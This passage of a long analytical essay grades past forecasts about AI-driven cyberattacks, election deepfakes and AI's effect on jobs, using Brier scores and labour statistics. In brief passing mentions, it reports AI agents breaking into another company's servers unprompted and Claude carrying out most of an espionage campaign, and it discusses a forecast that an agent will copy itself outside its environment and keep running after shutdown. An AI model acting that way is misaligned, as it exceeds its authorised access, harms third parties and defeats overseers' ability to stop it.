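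Another of the survey's questions was much better, because it could have tested calibration against hundreds of outcomes instead of one. About two-thirds of respondents thought their own organisation would probably have to respond to a major breach within twelve months. The organisers could have asked the same people a year later whether it had happened, and checked whether breaches were more common among those who had "no doubt" than among those who called one "highly unlikely".

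Pew Research Center (2014) set a threshold for damage when it asked whether a major cyberattack would cause widespread harm to a nation's security by 2025. It defined widespread harm as significant loss of life or losses "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". According to Next TV's *Pew: Many Internet Experts Predict Major Cyber Attack*, 61% of respondents said yes, although Pew had not drawn a random sample.

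NotPetya came closest, at about $10 billion according to Halstead and Righetti. Even the estimate that includes Ukraine, roughly $17 billion in 2026 dollars, is below $20 billion, the least that "tens of billions" can mean. So the majority was probably wrong, but not by much. WannaCry might have passed the threshold if the researcher who stopped it had found its kill switch several hours later.

In January 2023, the World Economic Forum's *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of ‘Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years’* (2023) announced that 93% of cybersecurity experts and 86% of business leaders believed a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" was likely within two years. Infosecurity Magazine's *#WEF23* (2023) reports that the answer they gave was "moderately or very likely". Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance might well call it moderately likely without expecting it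 to happen.

The most expensive known attack of the next two years was probably the one on Change Healthcare, which cost its owner about $3 billion. The CrowdStrike outage had wider effects, but it was an accident unrelated to geopolitics. The 93% were right if "catastrophic" means a week in which American pharmacies struggled to process prescriptions, but wrong if it means as bad as NotPetya. The poll would have been far more informative if respondents had been asked for a probability and a loss.

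### Seven questions with probabilities

Metaculus lets anyone submit a probability and combines the answers into a community forecast. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, two users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The final forecast from 84 people was 0.5%, and no such disaster happened.

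The threshold was far lower in Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), which concerned large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way* reproduces the criteria. One death, $10 million in damage, or a single hospital, government facility or $100 million company unable to carry out its basic functions would have met the damage requirement. A Manifold user asked whether a mass of fraudulent emails written by a model would count. The final forecast was 0.4%, and the answer was no. Because the criteria required so little damage, the lack of credible reports about AI's role may have mattered more than a lack of harm.

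Metaculus also ran a version of the question with a deadline of 30 September 2024, open to bots as well as people, and the forecast was 35%. With the same criteria, an event can't be more likely by September than by December, so the difference between 35% and 0.4% presumably comes from who was answering and when. The 0.4% was a final forecast, and on the last day of a question, forecasters can mostly tell from the news whether the event has happened. A fairer test would use the forecast from a fixed early date, such as the one Metaculus sets for scoring, which was two days after opening for both the $1 billion question and the 0.4% one.

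The same two users, dschwarz and will_aldred, also asked about smaller losses. The community gave an 8% chance that a theft would be widely blamed on an AI cyberattack before 2025 in their question *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*. A copy of the question on Manifold resolved no.

Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) opened on 9 December 2024 and covered only the rest of that month, about three weeks. The forecast was 5%, and the answer was no. At a steady rate, 5% in three weeks means about 56% in a year, which the forecasters probably didn't believe. People tend to give similar small probabilities to short and long periods. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers unprompted in July 2026, so the "no" for December 2024 was weak evidence about the next two years.

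The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Review of past predictions* that 2025 "may well" bring a large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI played an important causal role. By November of that year, only three forecasters had answered the resulting Metaculus question, *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal* (2025), and they gave such an attack a 19% chance.

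That month Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in which Claude had carried out most of the operation. Smith (2025), in *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, quotes the company calling it a "large-scale AI cyberattack", almost exactly Marcus's phrase. But the campaign had about thirty targets, and only some of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The prediction came true if "large-scale" refers to automation, but probably not if it refers to damage. We have no confirmed resolution that settles which reading applies.

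Marcus later counted 16 of 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. That count leaves out the cyberattack, which Marcus had listed under "low confidence, but worth discussing". Labeling a guess as a guess is fair, but someone who grades only the confident predictions can look very accurate while issuing any number of ungraded warnings.

The seventh is the RAND question about disruption of critical infrastructure. Its background text cited a survey in which half of respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an "AI-powered" attack within a year. In the more than six months the question was open, no attack met the RAND Forecasting Initiative's criteria, which were loose about damage but required a link to a state. An AI-written entry in the OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026), dated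 the day the question closed, also states that no major AI-driven cyber incident had yet occurred.

Here are the scores, using the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

| Event and deadline | Forecast | Forecasters | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack using LLMs, by 30 September 2024 | 35% | 32, bots allowed | No | 0.1225 |
| $10 million theft of intellectual property, by end of 2024 | 8% | 61 | No | 0.0064 |
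| Break-in by an AI system acting alone, by end of 2024 | 5% | 29, bots allowed | No | 0.0025 |
| $1 billion infrastructure disaster, by end of 2024 | 0.5% | 84 | No | 0.000025 |
| Major attack using LLMs, by end of 2024 | 0.4% | 132 | No | 0.000016 |
| Large-scale attack using generative AI, by end of 2025 | 19% | 3 | Disputable | 0.036 or 0.656 |
| State-linked AI attack on infrastructure, by 1 July 2026 | 4% | 67 | No | 0.0016 |

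The average score for the six settled questions is 0.022, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the 35% forecast. A naysayer who answered 0% every time would have a perfect score of 0. If we add Marcus's question, the naysayer still does better if we settle it as "no" (0 against 0.024), but does worse if we settle it as "yes" (0.143 against 0.113). Which forecaster did better therefore depends on what one person meant by "large-scale".

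Six negative outcomes are also weak evidence about the true risk. If each event had a 10% chance and they were independent, there would be a 53% chance that none would happen. The average chance would have to be above about 39% for the probability of six negative outcomes to fall below the usual 5% threshold. The evidence is even weaker because the events are not independent, since an attack that met one set of criteria would probably have met others. Luck would still matter with fifty questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster whose forecasts contain random errors beats a perfect forecaster over fifty questions 24% of the time.

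### The State of AI Report grades itself

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded them a year later. Of 69 predictions, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 did not come true (State of AI Report, 2026). That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial success counts as half.

A 48% success rate is hard to judge without stated probabilities. Someone who gave every prediction a 48% chance would get a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who gave every prediction a 90% chance would get 0.43, which is much worse, with the same successes and failures. The forecasters argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are of unlikely events. They may be right, but they would need to have stated how unlikely each event was.

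One prediction from 2025 was that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded it "partial". AI risks had reached the UN Security Council on 23 September, but the graders could not establish that an attack had triggered an emergency debate.

This grade is too generous by the writers' own earlier standard. State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* says that success requires an urgent session in response to a specific attack, and that a scheduled debate "does not clear the bar". The Security Council had already held a scheduled debate on AI in September 2025, so another discussion there is not a step towards the predicted event. The prediction should count as a miss, which would lower the score for the 2025 batch from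 45% to 40% but barely change the overall figure.

The writers warn readers to be suspicious of partial grades and publish a reason for each, so anyone can dispute this one. Few other yearly forecasters make that possible. They also found that their misses often had the right direction but the wrong date. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war within a year, and it did so later. Someone who warns of a cyber disaster "within a year" could likewise be right about the danger and wrong about the date, but the wrong date would still harm people who spent their savings on a shelter that year.

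Two of the open predictions should be easier to settle by the autumn of 2027. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading laboratory's closed model, the numbers needed to run it. The other is that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after its operators shut down the original. The second would be direct evidence on whether agents could be "persistent" in the way Amodei fears, though it could come true without any damage.

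### ZDNET's ten ways

Most yearly predictions never get this treatment. A typical example is the technology site ZDNET's list for 2026. In its opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *10 ways AI can inflict unprecedented damage in 2026*, the use of AI in attacks is expected to make earlier malware "appear benign by comparison". The headline has "can inflict", which is weaker than the "will do" in the web address that Eastgate Software gives for the article.

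Cybercrime Magazine's *Ransomware Remains A Top 10 AI Threat In 2026* (2026) lists all ten headings. None includes a number, so we can only grade a weak version of some of them:

| Prediction for 2026 | Can we score it? | Evidence to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled malware will unleash havoc | Not without a threshold | No worm did $10 billion in damage |
| AI agents will become every attacker's fantasy | No | Attackers used agents, but a fantasy is not an event |
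| Attackers will target AI tools through prompt injection, or hidden instructions | Yes, if one case is enough | Thieves used Binance's internal AI tool, but not necessarily through prompt injection |
| Attackers will use AI to deceive people | Yes | True, but it was already true in 2025 |
| AI will expose weak APIs, the connections between programs | Not without an earlier count | Unclear |
| Extortion will move beyond encrypting files | Yes, from the share of cases without encryption | Criminals named about 40% more victims on leak sites, which does not give that share |
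| Attacks will spread to industrial control systems | Yes | Attackers hit American water utilities, but AI's role is unproven |
| Impostors will get jobs inside companies | Yes, with a count | The Binance thieves posed as an employer instead |
| States will destabilise Western interests | No | Nobody defined "destabilise" |
| Poor handling of passwords and other credentials will continue | Yes | True, with or without AI |

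Most of the successful predictions were that something would continue. It took no expertise to predict that criminals would still deceive people and steal passwords. The bolder predictions came with no way to test them.

The headline is easier to grade than most of the list. The costliest known cyberattack of 2026 was the $6.3 billion theft from Binance, which is less than NotPetya's $10 billion, and no investigator has shown that AI was decisive. With a few weeks left in the year, AI has therefore not inflicted unprecedented damage in a single attack. This result doesn't refute the headline, because it uses the word "can", and the same would be true of any headline worded that way.

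ZDNET's article includes one figure, a prediction by Cybersecurity Ventures, the research company behind Cybercrime Magazine, that ransomware would cost the world $74 billion in 2026, up 30% from $57 billion. The rise in victims listed on leak sites is consistent with the forecast, but it doesn't measure cost, since many small victims could lose less than one large one. To grade the forecast, we would need totals for both years from a source other than Cybersecurity Ventures, which would otherwise be grading its own prediction. Even a correct figure would not show that AI caused the rise, because ransomware existed long before chatbots.

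An older estimate by the same company changed meaning when it was repeated. The company had projected that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion a year by 2025. At the World Economic Forum in January 2023, Albania's prime minister used the figure to describe cybercrime as the world's third-largest economy. Infosecurity Magazine's account presented the projected cost for 2025 as cybercrime's current "estimated revenue". What victims lose and what criminals earn are very different amounts. For example, a hospital that refuses to pay a ransom may still have to pay to rebuild its computers, even though the criminals receive nothing from it.

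Google's forecast is also hard to score. Briefly's *10 ways AI can inflict unprecedented damage in 2026* quotes Google's security teams as expecting attackers' use of AI to move "from the exception to the norm". Google's researchers now consider it safe to assume that all attackers use AI. That would make the forecast correct, but it is an assumption by the forecaster's own colleagues rather than a measurement. Scoring the forecast properly would require a sample of attacks from 2025 and 2026, with evidence of what AI did in each.

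Many of the people who make these predictions sell defences. Google's Mandiant sells incident response, and LastPass and NCC Group, which also issued warnings for 2026, sell password management and security consulting respectively. Solutions Review's *150+ Cybersecurity Predictions from Industry Experts for 2026* draws partly on "top solution providers". These companies gain from an alarming prediction and lose very little if nobody checks it at the end of the year. That incentive doesn't make them wrong, and they see more attacks than most people do.

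Long lists also produce successes by chance. If each of 150 independent predictions has a 5% chance of coming true, seven or eight will come true on average, and the chance that at least one does is 99.95%. A company can then advertise its successes and leave out the rest. To prevent this, we would have to grade the whole list.

Some vendors avoid the problem by predicting nothing definite. Trend Micro's *Security Predictions* calls threats "faster, more automated, and more coordinated than ever before", which describes the present. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Predictions for Autonomous AI* (2025) named 2026 the "Year of the Defender". Software companies fixed record numbers of flaws that year, but incident responders had so much work that some turned victims away, so the year could also be described as a good one for attackers.

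### Too slow on ability, too quick on damage?

Larger studies offer more outcomes, though mostly about AI's abilities. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 questions, of 172, whose outcomes are known. Among other results, forecasters underestimated AI's progress on four benchmarks:

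| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which AI experts underestimated progress even more than ordinary forecasters did. Expert status is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecast will be too high or too low.

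The participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. They expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A simple rule that nothing will change, like the naysayer's, does well until a year when something changes. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat that rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

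By 2025, people who followed AI closely had become better at forecasting AI's scores on tests. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field and worried about AI. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where they expected a score of 62% and AI reached 82%.

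Some forecasters expected AI companies to hesitate to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. They were wrong about the companies' behaviour as well as about AI. Their error suggests that people who forecast hacking ability should consider separately what models can do and what companies will report.

The same people estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to call these people bad forecasters, but they again underestimated AI. OpenAI's ratings describe what its models could help someone do, so higher ratings don't show that damage increased.

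The evidence that forecasters predict damage too early is weaker. Large majorities in the polls expected disasters that didn't happen, or that nobody could identify if they did. But on platforms that asked for probabilities, the crowds didn't predict disaster, apart from the one 35% forecast. Most of their forecasts were below 10%, and a few negative outcomes can't show that such forecasts were too high. The error seems to come mostly from people who treat "could" or "likely" as an expectation, and less from people who have to give a probability.

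Comparing the two records can also mislead, because AI achieved the benchmark scores in question, while the settled damage questions all came out "no". Any probability below 100% therefore looks too low for the benchmarks, and any probability above 0% looks too high for damage. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would seem to expect AI progress too late and damage too soon if we looked only at these questions.

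People sometimes underestimate AI's effect on the world. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One participant, writing at Planned Obsolescence, was too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the usual pattern. But the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Revenue is a poor guide to damage because customers buy useful software quickly, whereas a disaster also requires an attacker, a victim and a failure of defence.

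Two studies have measured accuracy on a larger set of questions. In one, the White Hat Cyber Tournament described in Lawfare, forecasters answered 32 yes-or-no questions about cybersecurity. Their median forecasts scored about 50% better than the average for all such questions on Metaculus. This is encouraging, but the better score could reflect easier questions rather than greater skill.

Metaculus found that its forecasts on AI questions in general beat simple baselines, and it disputed a claim that they were close to chance. The dispute was partly about a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, which is better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. But if 29% of the events happened, a forecaster who knew only that rate and always answered 29% would also get about 0.207. We can't tell how much skill the score reflects without knowing how many of the answers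 were "yes".

These studies justify raising forecasts of what AI will be able to do by next December, especially in hacking, but not raising forecasts of damage by the same factor. If forecasters think a model has a 40% chance of gaining some ability and the true chance is 80%, the risk from attacks that need this ability is twice what they estimated. But the total risk is only slightly higher than they estimated if most of it comes from attacks that criminals can already carry out.

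### When a warning prevents the harm

People whose warnings don't come true often reply that the warning worked. The standard example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Organisations spent years and an estimated several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and others that the repairs had prevented a disaster.

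The quiet New Year can't settle whether the danger was real. If repairs cut a 20% chance of disaster to 4%, a quiet outcome had a 96% chance. If the chance of disaster was never more than 1%, a quiet outcome had a 99% chance. That outcome therefore shifts the odds towards the sceptics, but only by about 3%.

Better evidence comes from systems that nobody repaired. Engineers could show that a fault was real by setting the clock forward on an old program and watching it fail. Sceptics point to countries such as Italy that did comparatively little and had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on old custom-built programs and used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing similar organisations with similar programs, some repaired and some not.

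WannaCry comes close to such a comparison, because Microsoft had already released a fix and only some computers had installed it. The worm could not use the flaw on computers that had the fix, which is strong evidence that a warning followed by a repair can prevent harm. The defence requires an actual repair, because Microsoft's warning did not protect people who ignored it.

The record on PHP2Shell is more mixed, because attackers did not break into unpatched servers en masse either. If they had compromised a tenth of the unpatched servers and almost none of the patched ones, the people who raised the alarm would have had an excellent case.

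A web host could produce even better evidence next time by updating its servers in random order, since it can't update them all at once. If attackers broke into 40 of the last thousand servers before the fix arrived, and 2 of the first thousand over the same days, the fix would have prevented about 38 break-ins per thousand servers. Random order matters because organisations that install fixes quickly usually have better security in other ways, so simply comparing them with slower organisations would overstate the fix's effect.

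A worldwide disaster has no control group, and the best substitute is a forecast recorded before the outcome. A person who gives a 20% chance of disaster if companies do nothing and 5% if they follow specific advice can later show whether the companies followed it. The advice has to be specific because somebody will have taken cybersecurity more seriously in any quiet year, so vague advice could always be said to have worked. If the advice did prevent a disaster, we should also expect a near miss or two, such as an attack that the recommended measures stopped partway through.

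Someone who predicted flatly that a disaster would happen can't excuse the miss by saying that defenders prevented it. Defenders usually respond to a visible threat, and a forecast should account for that. Many of the 39% who answered "no" to Pew's question in 2014 expected defenders to keep pace with attackers. The excuse does not apply to the 2017 poll either, because no repair made in response to it could have stopped hackers from trying AI.

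## Predictions about elections and jobs and how they turned out

Warnings about elections and jobs that give a date are easier to check than most cyber predictions, because elections happen on fixed days and governments publish employment figures every month. We can also use them to see whether forecasters outside computer security make the same mistakes as cyber forecasters.

### The elections of 2024

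In January 2024 the World Economic Forum (2024) named false information the most severe global risk over the next two years. Almost three billion people were due to vote, and the Forum expected "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". It attributed the growing concern largely to AI, which bad actors could use to flood the world with false stories.

The World Economic Forum says it based the ranking on the views of nearly 1,500 experts, policy-makers and industry leaders. The ranking is not a probability, since someone could consider misinformation the most severe risk and still give a disaster only a 10% chance. The two years ended in January 2026, but nobody can score the forecast because the Forum did not define a "challenge". We can at least partly test a more definite claim, that AI-generated fakes would change who won elections.

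The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, looked for such fakes by monitoring public reports during the campaigns. By May 2024 it had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, as TechInformed reported. In the UK general election that July, its researchers confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), according to IET (2024). Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* puts the figure at 11 for that summer's European elections. Volumes in the American campaign were "far higher" but still moderate, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the institute's report.

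The Alan Turing Institute found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected election results in 2024. Stockwell explains in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)* that there were few AI fakes compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that people who saw the fakes often already agreed with their message. But researchers who monitor public reports will miss any fake that nobody recognises, and counting viral fakes doesn't measure their effect on votes.

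Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan asked whether the fakes had needed AI. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database from the 2024 elections worldwide. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody had intended to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or an actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

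The best-known case was a January 2024 robocall in which a fake Joe Biden voice asked people in New Hampshire not to vote. The man who made the audio told reporters that it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. A voice impersonator would have charged more, but the saving can hardly have mattered to the consultant behind the call, who faced a $6 million fine.

These estimates address the question in the bottom row of the four-claim table, whether the harm would have happened without AI. They are less convincing for large campaigns, because at $300 each, ten thousand fakes would cost $3 million to make by hand and very little with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part is getting people to see a fake, and that extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans. They cite a News Literacy Project count in which fakes made without AI were seven times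 as common as AI-generated ones in the American election.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so they were assessing their own forecast. They used WIRED's list of 78 cases instead of compiling their own, which helps, but they concede that the list may have many gaps. The German Marshall Fund's list has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023. Comparing the two lists would give a rough estimate of how many cases both had missed. If 60 of the fund's 133 cases also appeared on WIRED's list, that would suggest WIRED had found about 45% of all cases, for a total of about 173. That estimate would be too low if both lists relied on the same news coverage.

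A question about election results would miss some of the harm that occurred. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians, several of whom were distressed by it. A real candidate also received online abuse after people wrongly claimed the candidate was an AI fake because of an edited-looking profile picture. Stockwell partly blames exaggerated talk about AI threats for this, so warnings about fakes can also do damage.

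### Elections since 2024

The use of AI in campaigns has grown since then. In Germany's 2025 election, about 7% of posts from the far-right AfD's party accounts on Facebook and Instagram contained AI-generated content, according to Democracy Reporting International. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) adds that the project considers its count almost certainly too low.

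That is a more than 2,700-fold increase in spending on advertisements that use AI, but it doesn't measure their effect on voters. Most of the money presumably paid for airtime. A campaign that uses AI for one picture in a $1 million advertisement may add the full $1 million to the total, even if it would have run a similar attack without AI. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that the vast majority of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns. Democrats swept the midterms, but this doesn't show that the advertisements failed, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them.

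A month before the midterms, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the warning and noted that 2024 was supposed to have been the "first AI election". Kapoor and Narayanan found similar fears before the 2020 US election and after the release of new AI models in 2019 and 2023. In 1912, people worried about retouched photographs, and a bill in the US would have made it a crime to edit someone's picture without consent. These false alarms are a reason to doubt new warnings, but a weak one, because the tools have improved each time.

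### Could AI have swayed voters unnoticed?

People who still believe the 2024 warnings can reply that successful persuasion leaves no trace. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that Iranian operatives placed almost 100 fabricated articles by seven imaginary reporters in real news outlets before OpenAI stopped them. The editors who published the articles had noticed nothing. Ahmed and colleagues also found that most popular chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

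The reply is partly right, because small effects are almost impossible to detect. Suppose AI fakes moved half a percentage point of voters from one candidate to the other. Researchers comparing people who saw the fakes with similar people who didn't would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. An ordinary poll has about a thousand. Half a point can decide a close election, so the monitoring studies can't rule out that AI changed a result somewhere. But the warnings were about large-scale disruption, and a shift of ten points would be hard to miss. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* and concluded that traditional influences overshadowed AI in 2024.

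Persuasion experiments can avoid the problem of detection. Researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot that argues for a candidate and others to talk to it about something else, then ask both groups how they would vote. Adding a third group that hears the same case from a person or an ordinary advertisement makes this an uplift trial for persuasion. But these experiments measure the effect only on people who agreed to take part. If a conversation changed the votes of 5% of participants, and a campaign could get 2% of the electorate to have one, the result would move by only 0.1 points. The shift would be smaller if the effect faded before election day or the other side did the same.

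A strong experimental result is evidence of what AI can do, but AI's effect on an election depends mainly on how many people it reaches, and that number may be changing. In a survey reported by Xinhua, one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Someone who can influence a popular chatbot's answers does not need to find an audience. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) lists attempts to do this with planted false data as one of the threats seen in 2025. The finding that distribution limited AI's influence in 2024 may therefore not hold for later elections.

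### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made one of the most quoted predictions about AI and work at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. He thought that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The 90% forecast was due between 10 June and 10 September 2025. Many retellings left out his statement that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

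If "the code" in Amodei's forecast meant all the code in the world, the forecast almost certainly failed. Microsoft's chief executive put the AI-written share of his company's code at about 30% in April 2025, according to Fortune (2026). *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, charitably took Amodei to mean only Anthropic's code. Seven months after the forecast, Amodei said it had come true there, but the post concluded that it had not.

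The forecast did come true at Anthropic later. In the filing for its share sale, the company put Claude's share of the code at 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (October 2026). The forecast was between about one month and one year late, depending on whom we believe about the autumn of 2025. That is a fairly small error for a forecast of what AI could do, and much smaller than most people expected. The blogger John Gruber had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that by March 2026 the figure might well be true of all the code written that day.

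Amodei never said how to measure code, so people still disagree about whether his forecast came true. In a forum discussion titled *Dario Amodei*, one participant judged it false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Another replied that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code.

The choice matters because AI's share of the lines can reach 90% without replacing any human work. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and AI adds 900 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer is as busy as before. If each extra line is worth 5% of an ordinary one, the value of the output rises by only 45%, although the number of lines rises tenfold. Daring Fireball made the same point about software that would not otherwise exist.

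Even where AI replaces human typing, programmers' other work limits the gain. If writing code takes 40% of their time and AI removes nine-tenths of that, the same work takes 64% of the original time, so they get about 1.6 times as much done. Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cites Anthropic's statement that the overall speed-up of its research and development was "well short of" double.

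Anthropic also did not need fewer programmers. *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports Amodei's argument that with Claude writing 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more. A forecaster who correctly predicted the 90% and inferred that nine in ten programmers would lose their jobs would have been badly wrong.

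### Which jobs warnings are due

Two months later, Amodei gave his main warning about jobs, telling Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said he expected AI to fully automate most of the tasks of people such as lawyers, accountants and project managers within 12 to 18 months (quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*).

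People exaggerated Suleyman's claim when they repeated it, much as they did with the Cylance poll. He spoke of "most" tasks, but the headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, said "all white-collar work". Automating a task is also different from eliminating a job. UTS (2026) pointed out that the forecast was circulating again in May as if it were new. A reader who counted 18 months from then would expect the change in November 2027, three months after the real deadline.

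Another headline added a date to a warning that had none. Angelo (2026), in *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027*, reports a November 2025 interview with Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist. In the article, Harris warns that AI threatens jobs, but he doesn't say when the jobs market would collapse. He says most industry leaders think AI as capable as a person could arrive in 2027.

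| Claim | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the code (Amodei) | June–September 2025 | Late, but true at Anthropic |
| AI may write essentially all of it (Amodei) | March 2026 | Not true of Anthropic as a whole |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, with 10–20% unemployment (Amodei) | May 2026–May 2030 | Not yet due |
| AI automates most white-collar tasks (Suleyman) | February–August 2027 | Not yet due |
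| "Jobs market collapse by 2027" (headline) | No date in the interview | Cannot be scored |
| No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI (McCrory) | July 2027 | Not yet due |

The last forecast comes from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, and contradicts the early part of Amodei's range. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar "bloodbath"* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen in the first group relative to the second.

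Comparing unemployment among workers in more and less exposed occupations is a better test than looking at the national rate, because a recession or a boom would affect both groups. But a graduate who has never found a first job has no previous occupation, so the comparison can miss the entry-level workers Amodei was worried about. McCrory acknowledges that companies have been hiring fewer young people for the most exposed jobs.

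### What the labour figures show

US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, which Lichtenberg notes is a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. About 10 million more people would have to be out of work for the rate to reach even 10%. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with about 1.6 million US layoffs a month for all reasons.

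The 208,000 figure includes only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it omits jobs lost when firms stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. Goldman's separate estimate of AI's net effect tries to include such losses. As of June, it was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the affected industries. At that pace, AI would take about thirteen years to raise unemployment by one percentage point.

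Some of the 208,000 may also be layoffs that would have happened anyway, since blaming AI can sound better to investors than blaming falling sales. Announcements seem to be a poor measure of what AI is doing, because the monthly totals vary widely without comparable changes in AI's capabilities. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. A forecast extrapolated from May would be about 460,000 such cuts a year, compared with about 15,000 from October.

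The labour market is weak in some respects. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, though economists had expected a rise of 90,000, and unemployment among young technology workers is above the rate for all technology workers. Higher unemployment in a small group barely changes the national rate. If a group makes up 2% of the workforce and its unemployment rate rises by five percentage points, the national rate rises by only 0.1 points. The figures are therefore strong evidence against mass unemployment so far, but much weaker evidence that AI hasn't kept anyone from getting a first job.

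### Why jobs change more slowly than AI

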